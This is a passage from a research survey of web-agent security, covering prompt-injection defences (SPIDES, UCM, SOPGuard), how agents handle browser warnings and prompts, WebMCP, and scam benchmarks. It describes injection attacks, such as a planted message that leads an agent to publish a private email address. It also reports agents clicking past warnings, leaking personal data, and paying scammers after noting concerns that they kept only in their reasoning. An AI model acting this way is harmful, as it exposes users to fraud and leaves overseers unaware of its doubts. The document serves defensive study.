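
- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor the text being sent contains anything untrusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the receiving origin may read everything in the context and in the text being sent.

Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site has to pass the first test, because the user may be logged in there. Typing without submitting has to pass only one of the two tests. SPIDES always blocks the agent from running scripts. If any other action doesn't meet its requirement, SPIDES asks the user. On the shop page, these rules give the following results.

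| Items the agent has revealed | Click "buy" at the shop | Type the card number into the shop's form | Type the card number into another site's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Card only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Review only | Asks the user | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Card and review | Asks the user | Allowed | Asks the user |

In the first two rows, SPIDES lets the agent type the card number into another site's form because no untrusted text has reached the agent, so an attacker can't have prompted the decision. SPIDES therefore protects against attackers more than against the agent's own mistakes. If the other site isn't on the user's list, though, its text also counts as untrusted, and revealing any of it has the same effect as revealing the review.

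To test the design, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that any planted instruction reaching the main model would succeed, so the test software then replaced the model's response with a fixed series of harmful actions. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. This result depends on correct labels and on an ideal user, who in the tests refused every request that an attacker had influenced. The tests did not measure whether real users read such requests.

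With SPIDES, the agents completed 67.1 to 86.1 per cent of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the completion rate was about 5 to 11 percentage points lower than with no defence. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than with no defence, because SPIDES hid the login details that had led the provider's safety filters to block some tasks.

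*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents UCM, a system that hides untrusted content in a similar way but doesn't label its readers. The agent can question a second model about the hidden text, but the answer has to be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. This keeps instructions out of the answers but still allows false data, such as a wrong price. On MicroNet, UCM stopped every planted instruction, while 43.3 to 63.3 per cent of attacks using false data succeeded. These percentages are rough because MicroNet has only six such attacks.

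### Is origin the right unit?

Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is not sufficient, because private and public areas often share an origin, and not necessary, because many ordinary tasks require data to move between origins. They support each point with a MicroNet case that they ran 25 times.

In the first case, a message on a social network instructed the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same site, so SOPGuard detected no mismatch and never prompted the user. The address leaked in all 25 runs with SOPGuard, while SPIDES stopped the attack every time.

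In the second, the user wanted to check a discount on a speaker. The agent had to take the product's name from a deals site and look it up on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in every run, 33 times in total, although the product name was harmless. SPIDES did not ask for approval in 21 runs and asked nine times in total in the other four.

The first case is a serious objection to relying on origin alone, because most people would consider that leak as bad as one between two sites. The second case is less typical. Across all of MicroNet, with each system's normal settings, SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task and SOPGuard averaged 0.22. SPIDES makes more requests because it also guards clicks and submissions that untrusted text may have influenced. When Zverev and colleagues added requests to SOPGuard until it gave the same guarantees, SPIDES completed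 more tasks with up to eight approvals.

They also report that 53.2 to 73.2 per cent of MicroNet's attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. But half of the 56 attacks aimed to trigger an unauthorised action and 26 stayed within one origin, and SOPGuard doesn't check for either. Its results on SOPBench and MicroNet can both be right because the benchmarks test different things.

SPIDES also still relies on origins. Its lists of readers name the user and particular origins, so it can't distinguish between two people on the same social network. In the profile case, the permitted-flow test let the agent type the email address into the public field. The attack failed at the next step because saving the profile required a click and the agent had read untrusted text. The researchers acknowledge that some leaks within a site could get through.

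The main argument for using origin is that every web page already has one, without any work by the site. Trail of Bits' key recommendation to browser developers was to extend the same-origin policy to agents. SPIDES relies on sites to label their pages. If a trusted shop hasn't done so, SPIDES treats everything on its pages as trusted and public by default. The agent would then read the planted review in full, and nothing would mark the card number as private. An origin check would still detect an attempt by the agent to type that card number into another site's form.

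Iqbal criticises both approaches. In a crawl of 1,270 popular pages, the browser recorded 58.7 per cent of third-party elements as the site's own, mostly because outside scripts had written them into the page. Chrome can hide an advertiser's frame, but not an advertisement that a script has inserted among the shop's own text. Site operators' labels would also miss some of this material, because operators don't always know what the scripts will add.

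Origin is therefore too coarse to be the only rule, but it remains useful as a minimum. A browser could check origins everywhere and apply finer labels on sites that supply them. None of these groups has tested that combination.

### The work for sites, users and agents

| Design | Who labels pages | When or how often it asks the user | Effect on tasks | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Nobody; the browser and the model assign origins | 0.22 times per completed task on MicroNet | Success rates changed by at most 1.2 percentage points | 2.07–5.79% more time, plus extra model calls |
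| Chrome | Nobody | Before opening certain sensitive sites, using saved passwords, paying or sending messages | No published figures | No published figures |
| INTACT | Nobody; code records who wrote each element | In 112 of 1,091 tasks | 3.7% of tasks lost functionality | Planning took 34 times as long at the median |
| SPIDES | Site operators; the user lists trusted sites | 1.84 times per completed task on MicroNet | Agents completed 67.1–86.1% of tasks | About twice the model cost |

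INTACT's request figures come from plans for single pages, so they aren't comparable with MicroNet's. Many of its requests would also have little to do with security. In 58 of the 112 tasks, the third party was a service that manages cookie notices. In another 22, it was a second web address belonging to the site's own company, which INTACT couldn't match to the site.

The 3.7 per cent figure for lost functionality is also uncertain. It comes from a language model's comparison of the two planners' plans, which were never carried out, and the model couldn't reach a verdict on about a third of each planner's plans. By a stricter count, INTACT's plans lacked 30 per cent of the steps in the conventional plans, though some of the missing steps only dismissed cookie notices. About half of the missing steps were in parts of the page that INTACT never examined closely. INTACT also can't compare values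 in different elements, so it would struggle to pick the cheapest laptop from a list.

INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan each task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the model's decisions in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version. The cost is less than half a cent per task.

Designs that rely on site operators may need only modest initial labelling. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site to mark the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Zverev and colleagues compare their labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. Keeping labels correct as pages change is harder. Iqbal notes that a single mislabelled element raised the success rate of attacks on UCM from zero to 6 per cent. Site operators have also been slow to adopt earlier protections,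 such as Content Security Policy.

Iqbal suggests that INTACT's record of who wrote each element could give other defences information that sites don't provide. This would help a system like SPIDES tell a shop's own text from an advertiser's. The shop would still have to mark which text came from customers and which details are private, because its own server delivers both.

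## What happens to browser warnings and permission prompts when an agent meets them?

SOPGuard and SPIDES ask the user when their rules can't settle a case, as ordinary browsers have long done with warnings and permission prompts. In tests of eight agents in late 2025, six never displayed a phishing warning that an ordinary browser would have shown. When a prompt did appear, the answer varied by product.

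### What a browser learns from a glance or a click

Browsers often show an interstitial, or full-page, warning because of a problem with the site's certificate, the file the browser uses to verify the site's address and encrypt the connection. They also often show one because the site is on a list of reported phishing and malware pages, such as Google's Safe Browsing list. Most warnings let the user continue, because the user may have information the browser lacks, for example that the page belongs to their own office printer. The design assumes that anyone who continues has looked at the warning and has such a reason.

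A browser shows a permission prompt when a site requests access to something sensitive, such as the camera, or permission to send notifications. The browser draws the prompt outside the page so the site's scripts can't click "Allow". Clicking it is supposed to mean that the user wants the site to have that access.

User activation is the click or key press that a browser requires before a page can open pop-ups or use similar functions. It involves no question to the user and shows only that somebody is interacting with the page.

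Human users ignore some browser warnings, and how often they do so varies by warning and browser. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data on more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued through about a tenth of Firefox's phishing and malware warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For certificate warnings, they continued through a third in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome.

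### Eight agents compared with their own browsers

In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) took 15 measurements of eight commercial products and recorded 30 privacy concerns. They counted a concern only if a person using the agent's underlying browser directly would not have faced it. For agents that run on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, they compared against Chrome because few people browse with plain Chromium.

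Every agent had at least two concerns, and Browserbase's Director had seven. Seven of the 30 concerns are only that an agent sends page content to a model on a company's servers, so the total is not a count of broken protections. Another is that Director uses an outdated browser. The other 22 are eight failures to protect against dangerous sites, three concerns about tracking or stored profiles, five about answers to dialogs, and six leaks of personal information.

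To test the agents' decisions, the researchers built a shoe shop that linked to two product pages on other domains, one ordinary and one containing the prompt under test. The user asked only for the cheapest shoes and named only the shop, so the agent had no sign that the user trusted the other domains. In some versions, the page withheld the price until the visitor answered the prompt. The last two columns of the table show the results for those versions.

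| Agent | Reported phishing page | Self-signed certificate | Cookie banner | Request to send notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Warning | Warning; agent asked the user | Accepted all | Ignored |
| Claude for Chrome | Warning | Warning; agent refused to continue | Rejected all | Agent could not answer |
| ChatGPT Agent | No warning | Page did not load | Accepted all | Denied automatically |
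| Perplexity Comet | No warning | Warning; agent refused to continue | Ad blocker removed it | Agent could not answer |
| Amazon Nova Act | No warning | Warning; agent refused to continue | Accepted all | Agent could not answer |
| Google Project Mariner | No warning | Warning; agent asked the user | Told the user | Asked the user |
| Browserbase Director | No warning | No warning; agent continued | Rejected all | Denied automatically |
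| Browser Use | No warning | Warning; agent continued | Accepted all | Granted automatically |

These results mix three different failures. The product may never display a warning, the agent may see one and continue anyway, or a fixed setting may apply the same answer to every site's permission request.

### Warnings that never appeared

For the phishing test, the researchers sent each agent to a harmless test page on the Safe Browsing list. Claude Computer Use and Claude for Chrome displayed a warning, which came from the browsers they ran in. The other six products showed no warning to either the agent or the user.

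Director also gave no warning about expired, revoked or self-signed certificates, and Browser Use gave no warning about revoked certificates. A self-signed certificate is one a site issues to itself, without a recognised authority to vouch for it.

Ukani and colleagues describe how a missing warning could harm a user who is still involved in the task. An agent managing the user's email follows a link to a fake bank and asks the user to log in. The user's own browser would have warned them about the site, but without that warning they may assume that the agent has checked it. Some agents might recognise the fake on their own, but the browser's warning would have appeared whether or not anyone recognised it.

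This failure is the easiest to repair because it comes from how developers assembled the product. They can restore the warning without making the model better at judging websites.

### Warnings and requests that agents answered

Browser Use displayed a warning about a self-signed certificate, and the Claude Sonnet model running it clicked through to finish the task. Claude Computer Use, which also ran a Sonnet model, asked the user instead. So the software and instructions around a model probably also affect how it responds to a warning.

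One product clicking through a warning doesn't show how often agents ignore warnings, and many Chrome users in 2013 would have continued too. But a person might have recognised the site, while Browser Use's agent had only the instruction to find a shoe price. ChatGPT Agent's browser avoided the problem by not loading the page. Planted text can't persuade an agent to click past a block that has no button, but such a block also stops the agent from opening a harmless site with a badly maintained certificate.

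Cookie banners are part of the website, so agents can reach them more easily than browser warnings. The test banner had buttons for accepting and rejecting all cookies, so rejecting them took no more effort than accepting them. Even so, four of the eight agents accepted all cookies in at least one of three layouts. Claude Computer Use and ChatGPT Agent did so only when the page hid the price, which ChatGPT Agent could have read in the page's source code instead.

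Only Claude Computer Use, Project Mariner and ChatGPT Agent could operate the browser's own permission prompts. The tests covered requests for notifications, the webcam, passkey creation and storage access, which lets an embedded site use cookies it otherwise couldn't. The three agents mostly ignored the prompts when they could finish the task without answering them. When a page withheld its price, Project Mariner asked the user about notifications and storage access.

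Websites can also request personal details through an ordinary form, which triggers no browser prompt. The researchers gave the agents details of an invented user and tested them on pages that offered a price or discount in return for information. The pages contained no prompt injection. Most agents entered placeholders or reported that they could not get the price. Claude Computer Use and Director supplied the user's email address, postcode and login details from an earlier conversation. In further tests, they also gave the user's age, race and sexual orientation. Director entered a credit card number, while an override alert stopped Claude Computer Use from doing so.

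### Settings that answer for everyone

Browser Use granted every request to send notifications. According to its source code, this was to avoid fingerprinting, in which sites recognise a browser by its combination of settings. ChatGPT Agent and Director denied every such request. In all three products, the developer's settings determined the answer, regardless of the site or the user's task.

Fixed settings also determined what happened to some cookie banners. When Browser Use ran on Chromium, it loaded an extension that dismisses cookie banners by accepting them. Comet's ad blocker stopped the banners from loading, so the site received neither an acceptance nor a refusal.

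A fixed refusal of permission prompts still holds when an agent operates the browser, because page text can't change it. Page text can't change a fixed approval either, but that setting gives every site the access the prompt was meant to control. Both settings take the choice away from the user, who may want notifications from a bank but not from a shoe shop.

### Protections that ask nobody

Three browser protections worked in all eight products:

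- **HTTPS upgrades:** when an agent requested a page over an unencrypted connection, the browser switched to an encrypted one. ChatGPT Agent blocked the connection instead.
- **Mixed content rules:** when an encrypted page tried to load parts over an unencrypted connection, the browser upgraded images and blocked the rest, including scripts and embedded frames.
- **Network state partitioning:** the browser kept caches and similar data separate for each site, so a tracker could not use them to recognise a visitor elsewhere.

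Browser protections that don't depend on a user's decision work the same way when an agent replaces the person, but developers can still weaken them. For example, Chrome separates some of the data that embedded sites store according to the site the user is visiting, though it doesn't do this for cookies by default. Nova Act and Browser Use provided only Chromium's weaker default, even when Browser Use ran on the user's installed copy of Chrome. As a result, their users were easier to track than Chrome's, even though no agent had made a bad choice.

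### What has changed since the tests

Ukani and colleagues' record of vendor responses ends on 2 December 2025. By then, Perplexity had patched Comet's missing phishing warning. Browserbase had replaced Director's browser, which was 16 major versions out of date in September, but had dismissed all four reports about the product. OpenAI had dismissed the report about ChatGPT Agent. Amazon and Google were still investigating, and Amazon had paid a bounty. Anthropic had asked for more information, and Browser Use's developers had not replied. The researchers list none of the eight products as withdrawn, though ChatGPT Agent had replaced OpenAI's Operator.

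According to 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026), Chrome's auto browse acts on the user's own device, whereas Project Mariner used a browser on Google's servers. An agent in ordinary Chrome should inherit Chrome's warnings, as Claude for Chrome did in Ukani and colleagues' study, but that study predates auto browse. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users to review the agent's plan before it starts and confirm sensitive steps. It also says the agent may share personal information with the sites it chooses.

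### Does an agent's click count as the user's?

WebKit's *The User Activation API*, from the developers of Safari's browser engine, describes activation, in which a click or key press starts a hidden timer and certain functions work only while it is running. Some of these functions also use up the activation. For example, a page that opens the device's sharing menu after a click needs another click to open a pop-up. An embedded frame from another origin needs its own click. These limits protect people from floods of pop-ups and dialogs.

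The activation timer lasts five seconds in Chrome, according to *Browser Basics User Gestures* (Eric, 2020), a figure Eric last checked in June 2025. Eric calls activation a weak protection because it sometimes allows things the user didn't want and blocks things they did want.

A page's scripts can't fake a user's click, because the HTML standard, which Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, quotes, accepts only events marked `isTrusted`. Browsers put this mark on real input but not on events that a script on the page creates. But an agent works from outside the page, through the browser or the operating system, so its clicks can carry the mark.

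Test code from Chromium (2025) suggests that Chrome treats its built-in agent's clicks much like a person's. The tests require the agent's click to produce the usual sequence of mouse movement, press, release and click, and require the browser to register a user interaction. One test checks that the agent holds the mouse button down for a set time. The tests do not directly check the activation record that the HTML standard describes.

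Ukani and colleagues' storage tests provide more direct evidence that an agent's click can meet a requirement meant for a person. A site can request storage access only after a user gesture, so the researchers put a button on the page for the agent to click. In the detailed results, the browser then granted access automatically in four products: Claude Computer Use, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Nova Act. The number given in the paper's text is five.

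No browser maker appears to have published a policy on whether an agent's clicks should count as the user's. Such a policy would be hard to enforce against products like Claude Computer Use, which controls the whole desktop and sends the browser what looks like ordinary mouse input.

User activation still partly holds when an agent is the operator. A page still can't open pop-ups without a recent click or key press, but that input no longer shows that a person is present. A page that gets an agent to click can, for the next few seconds, do things such as open a payment dialog. The payment itself may still need a separate confirmation.

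### WebMCP: declared tools in place of clicks

Chrome's documentation, quoted in PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last*, calls the present method "actuation", in which an agent simulates clicks and typing "as though it were the human user". A proposed standard called WebMCP (Web Model Context Protocol) instead lets a site tell agents directly what it allows them to do. The site offers tools, which are functions with a name, a description and a list of inputs. A laptop shop might offer a search tool and a checkout tool. The agent calls one with the right details, and the shop's own code carries out the search or checkout on the visible page.

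The browser passes tool descriptions and calls between the page and the agent, so it can enforce its own rules there, as Brosset (2026) points out in *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps*. Some rules need no human judgement. Google (2026) explains in its overview that an embedded frame from another origin can't register tools unless the page around it gives permission. Other websites also can't use a site's tools by default.

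Google (2026) asks website developers to mark tools that have serious consequences, such as transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. Developers can also mark tools that only read data. The site makes these claims itself, so a dishonest shop could describe a purchase as harmless, and the user might not be asked to consent. In separate guidance, Google (2026) tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless the site clearly says otherwise. This helps when a careless site leaves a tool unmarked, but it doesn't stop a dishonest site from marking the tool falsely.

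Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, shows that a tool's name can mislead an agent even when the developer didn't intend it to. An agent might call a tool named "finalizeCart" to review the basket, but end up buying everything in it. A site could also add inputs for age, location and pregnancy to a dress search that needs only a size and a price, and an agent that knows these details about the user might fill them in.

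The group drafting WebMCP has debated who should ask the user for consent. Minutes from December 2025 (W3C, 2025) record worries that the site and the agent might both ask about the same action, and that a malicious site might get its own wording into a browser dialog that people trust.

The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, addressed this with a call named `requestUserInteraction()`, which lets a page show something like a confirmation dialog while a tool is running and wait for the result. In an undated early copy of the draft, the steps for browsers to follow are only a note to fill them in later. Nothing in that copy requires the browser to check that a person, not the agent, answered. At the W3C meeting on agentic browsing in November 2025, a participant had already remarked that an agent can just click "yes" when a site asks for confirmation, according to W3C.

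In June 2026, the group discussed replacing the call with `requestUserInput()`, which would have three modes. The minutes, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), describe them as follows:

| Mode | How the user would answer | Who could see the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | On the page that offered the tool | The page |
| Form | In a form that the agent's software displays | The agent's software and the tool, but not the language model |
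| URL | At a separate web address | The site at that address, without passing through the agent |

The group agreed to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the other two. The interactive mode suits someone sitting at the browser, but it puts the question on a page that the agent may be able to click. The URL mode would keep sensitive answers away from the agent and help when the agent runs on a remote server and the user is on a phone. A participant pointed out that the browser doesn't always know an agent is in control. Google's guidance for website developers still named the older call as of its last update on 1 September 2026.

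WebMCP is still experimental, and sites can try it with real users in a public trial that began with Chrome 149. The draft is neither a W3C standard nor on the formal path to becoming one. According to the August minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), W3C's architecture, privacy and security groups were reviewing the proposal but had not officially responded.

Farolino, one of the draft's editors, wrote that month that Microsoft and Google had found WebMCP far better for users than simulated clicks, and that Mozilla supports the part that lets sites define tools in JavaScript. W3C TAG's *Incubation* records an informal discussion in W3C's architecture group in which one participant expected sites to exploit the proposal at the expense of privacy.

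## Can agents recognise phishing and fraud by themselves?

Agents can usually recognise a fraudulent website when asked to check it, but they don't reliably refuse to deal with one while doing a task. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested agents running six models on rebuilt scam sites. When asked directly, the agents identified 97 per cent of the scams. When given a task on the same sites, they completed the payment or other harmful step in 11 to 35 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

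### What phishing defences leave to the user

Phishing is fraud in which someone imitates a trusted organisation to obtain logins, card details or money. Software catches only part of it. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days, and some agentic browsers have failed to show a warning even for a site already on a blocklist. Users have to catch the rest themselves. They need to check whether the web address is really the shop's, doubt implausible discounts and unexplained fees, and leave without buying if they suspect fraud.

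An agent can remove these checks even when the user is still present. In 2025, Guardio's *Scamlexity* tested Perplexity's Comet with an email that claimed to be from a bank but came from an unrelated address. Comet opened the link in the email, which led to a live phishing page, and invited the user to log in. The user would have typed the password without seeing the sender's address or the link.

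Guardio also ran the fake Walmart test described earlier. Comet paid in some runs, but in others it refused to buy or handed the checkout to the user. Guardio sells protection against scams and published no counts, so its tests show only that an early product could fail in these ways.

### ScamWorld's 363 rebuilt scams

Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and hosted them locally, because scam sites tend to disappear quickly and an agent using a live one could send real money to a criminal. The collection covers 26 languages and 16 scenarios, including fake shops, investment schemes and rentals. They built 53 legitimate sites in the same way, to check that an agent wasn't avoiding fraud only because it failed to finish any task.

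In each of the 377 scam tasks, the agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental. The task ends in a single action, such as paying, submitting a password or giving access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The site always shows a sign of the fraud before that point, for example a deposit payable to a private individual. About half of the original pages already showed such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the rest.

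A run counts as a deception if the agent takes the final action, whatever it writes to the user afterwards, and as a detection if the agent stops and warns the user.

| Model | Took the final action on a scam site | Identified the scam when asked | Called a legitimate site a scam when asked | Completed the errand on legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
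| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 2% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 6% | 100% |

A model's skill at identifying scams is a poor predictor of how safely it shops. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified the fewest scams when asked but had one of the lower rates of being deceived while shopping. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified nearly all of them but was deceived most often.

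When asked directly, the agents also identified 95 per cent of the sites that had deceived them. This doesn't prove they noticed the fraud during the errand, because a direct question points the model to what it should look for. But in 220 of the 492 runs in which the agent was deceived, it had written down a risk specific to that site before taking the final action. In one of these runs, the agent questioned a rental deposit that was payable to a private owner and, according to the site, would not count towards the rent. It then paid the deposit.

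In 164 of those 220 runs, the concern appeared only in the model's reasoning and not in the responses that accompanied its actions, so a person watching might not have seen it.

The agents mostly judged sites by what the pages said. Only 3.2 per cent of their warnings relied on the web address alone, and hiding the address made little difference. In a test where two of the models could consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs. Judging a site by its text works badly against a scam that resembles an ordinary business. Only 13 sites deceived all six models, and 186 deceived none, but the odds of deception were more than twice as high when the site had a plausible address under its own brand.

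ScamWorld may make fraud easier to spot than it is on the open web, where a fake shop can take the money without revealing anything first. But the tests did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Manic (2026) reports in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* that Claude Opus was the only one of nine models that never bought the fake deal.

ScamWorld also leaves out how an agent reaches a scam. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Depending on the chatbot, between 4 and 15 per cent of answers included a risky site, such as one impersonating a retailer. Only 9 per cent of those answers included a warning to avoid the site.

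### Agents pay more readily than they disclose passwords

Agents in ScamWorld went ahead in 28 per cent of runs where the scammer wanted a payment, but in only 2 per cent where the scammer wanted credentials, card details or wallet access. Among runs where the agent raised a concern, it still continued in 328 of 1,433 involving payments, compared with 3 of 360 involving credentials, cards or wallets.

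One plausible reason is that a request for a password or recovery phrase looks suspicious on almost any unfamiliar site, whereas a payment is often part of the task, as when a user asks an agent to buy a laptop. The agent then has to judge for itself, from the payee and the terms, whether the payment is a mistake. Investment schemes and sellers who never deliver had the highest deception rates, at 34 and 31 per cent respectively. Shopping scams are also the most common kind of fraud, according to a survey that Wu and colleagues cite.

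### What one sentence of warning costs

Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash with one sentence added to the user's request to warn the agent that some websites may be scams and that it should check before paying or sharing details. The deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, and on payment tasks it fell from 34 to 2 per cent.

The warning also made the agents slightly worse at tasks on legitimate sites, where they completed all 159 runs without it and 154 of 159 with it. Four of the five failures came from Qwen3.8 Flash.

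Even this seemingly small drawback matters because most shopping takes place on legitimate sites. At these rates, the warning would stop more frauds than legitimate purchases only if scams made up more than about a ninth of the sites the agent visited. It could still be worthwhile at a much lower share, since an abandoned purchase usually harms the user less than a fraud. Five failures are too few to estimate the trade-off precisely.

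A different sentence, stating that payments were real and irreversible, barely helped, so reminding an agent of the stakes evidently did not have the same effect as telling it to check. The reminder turned 77 deceived runs into detections, but 61 other runs changed from detection to deception.

### Voicing suspicion and submitting anyway

An earlier benchmark, Scammer4U, focused on personal data. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, with 91 simulated scam sites and ten harmless ones. They gave agents an invented user's details, including a social security number, a payment card and a password, and counted the sessions in which at least one such critical item reached the attacker.

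The researchers tried four levels of guidance. The strongest told the agent to pause before any submission and consider whether the site was safe.

| Model | No guidance | Privacy reminder | Phishing checklist | Pause before submitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5% | 36.4% | 19.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.0% | 47.7% | 38.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.3% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 77.4% |
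| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 81.8% | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| All four | 72.7% | 62.4% | 51.9% | 49.4% |

Roy and colleagues decided in advance that guidance would count as sufficient if it cut the overall rate by 30 points, but the largest cut was 23.3 points. They recorded no leaks on the harmless sites, though this doesn't show how many ordinary tasks the agents could complete there.

Roy and colleagues found that, with the strongest guidance, agents submitted critical data in 35.9 per cent of sessions in which they had described the site as suspicious, and in 66.1 per cent of sessions in which they had not. Agents that voiced suspicion therefore leaked data less often, although the project's web page describes the 30.2-point difference as if suspicion had increased leaks. Suspicion may not have caused the whole difference, since some sites could have been both easier to recognise and easier to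 refuse.

Urgency cues such as countdown timers, a common pressure tactic in scams, made no statistically reliable difference to leaks. The comparison used pairs of sites that differed only in these cues.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The most obvious conflict is over passwords and similar secrets. Agents seldom gave them away in ScamWorld, but leaked critical data in most Scammer4U sessions without guidance. Three differences probably contribute:

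- **Models:** Scammer4U used older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked in 54.5 per cent of unguided sessions there, while ScamWorld tested its successor, Haiku 5.5.
- **Data supplied:** every Scammer4U agent carried a full profile of secrets into a site designed to collect them. Most ScamWorld deceptions involved payments.
- **Definition of failure:** Scammer4U counted a leak when one critical item reached the attacker. ScamWorld required the agent to complete the task's final action.

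Some Scammer4U sites also contained prompt injections, whereas ScamWorld reproduced fraud aimed at people. The data given to agents can't explain everything, because some ScamWorld requests included a password, code or recovery phrase, and no agent submitted it. Newer models may be more careful with secrets.

However, the problem may not have gone away. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tested twelve models on plain sites without prompt injections or hidden text, and reports that the sites obtained sensitive data even from agents explicitly told not to share it. Nobody has yet run the same models through all these benchmarks, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to better models.

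### 1Password's short safety document

Longer guidance produced a bigger improvement in a test by 1Password, which sells a password manager and so has a commercial interest in how agents handle credentials. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes 30 workplace scenarios in which agents used simulated email, web pages and a password vault, and the danger was part of a normal request. Eight models ran each scenario three times without special guidance and three times with a 1,200-word document on how to think about threats.

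Average safety scores ranged from 35 to 92 per cent without the document and from 95 to 99 per cent with it. Critical failures, such as sending a password to an attacker, fell from 287 to 10 across all runs. Both warning and refusing earn credit in these scores, so they can't be converted into ScamWorld's deception rates.

An agent can recognise phishing too late. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-performing model without the guidance document, typed a real password into an imitation login page and only then pointed out that the address was wrong. When given the document, which told models to examine an address before opening it, the same model flagged the link while summarising the inbox.

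In one scenario, a user asked the agent to forward meeting notes that happened to contain database passwords. All eight models forwarded the passwords in every run without the document, but six of them caught the passwords every time when they had it.

1Password wrote both the scenarios and the document meant to remedy the failures. Meller says the document mentions none of the scenarios, but its rules on addresses and on reading material before sharing it closely match two of the failures. The company also doesn't report how many legitimate requests agents wrongly refused. The result is good evidence that instructions can change behaviour on familiar threats, but weaker evidence about scams that the instructions' writers didn't have in mind.

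### Do agents treat the request as permission?

Wu and colleagues suggest that agents continue after recognising a risk because they treat the user's request as authorisation for anything the site requires. For example, an agent asked to withdraw a bonus might pay a fee larger than the bonus because the site presents the fee as a condition of withdrawal.

The agents' explanations fit this. Agents expressed some concern in 354 of the runs in which they were deceived, and in 317 of those they cited the user's request as a reason to continue. In 1,230 of the 1,700 runs in which agents detected a scam, by contrast, they wrote that the request did not cover the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

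But a model's stated reason may not be what produced its action. Agents were also not clearly more or less likely to continue after noting a concern when the request included a spending limit, although one might expect them to treat a budget as permission to spend.

The warning experiment is a better test because it changed the request itself. Of 132 deceived runs in which the agent had already named a risk, 130 became detections once the user's request included the warning. Failure to notice therefore can't fully explain why those agents were deceived. Chance can't fully explain the reversals either, since the sentence about real payments reversed only 77 of the same models' 287 deceived runs. What the user asks for clearly affects whether an agent acts on a doubt. The warning may have removed a permission the agent had assumed, or it may just have led the agent to put more weight on caution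 and less on finishing the task.

Evidence from outside fraud supports the same conclusion. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stopped recorded agent tasks at a risky moment and had 20 models choose the next step. In one case, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data to an outsider chose to send it when the user had approved the sharing in advance and was no longer available. Similarly, in the earlier Operator trial, the agent didn't ask after its user had said they would be away. Both cases changed permission and supervision together, so neither isolates the effect of permission.

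Shang and colleagues also found that the leading models acted unsafely in 27 to 40 per cent of cases where the request could not be fulfilled safely, compared with 5 to 7 per cent where it could. A scam shop is the harder kind of case, because the agent's only safe option is to leave the task undone.

### Would a person have done better?

No study here tests people on the same tasks and sites as agents, and ScamWorld has no human baseline. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) cites phishing simulations in which roughly 9 to 20 per cent of people fell for the message, which overlaps with ScamWorld's 11 to 35 per cent. The overlap doesn't mean much because opening a bad link in a work email is a very different task from completing a purchase.

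In Scammer4U, 16 human reviewers tried to tell the simulated sites from captures of real phishing pages and were right only 47.5 per cent of the time. Every page showed a scam, real or simulated, so the result is evidence that the simulations are realistic, but it does not show whether the reviewers would have entered their card numbers. It is therefore still unknown whether letting an agent do the shopping makes a user more or less likely to lose money to fraud.

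### What recognition can protect

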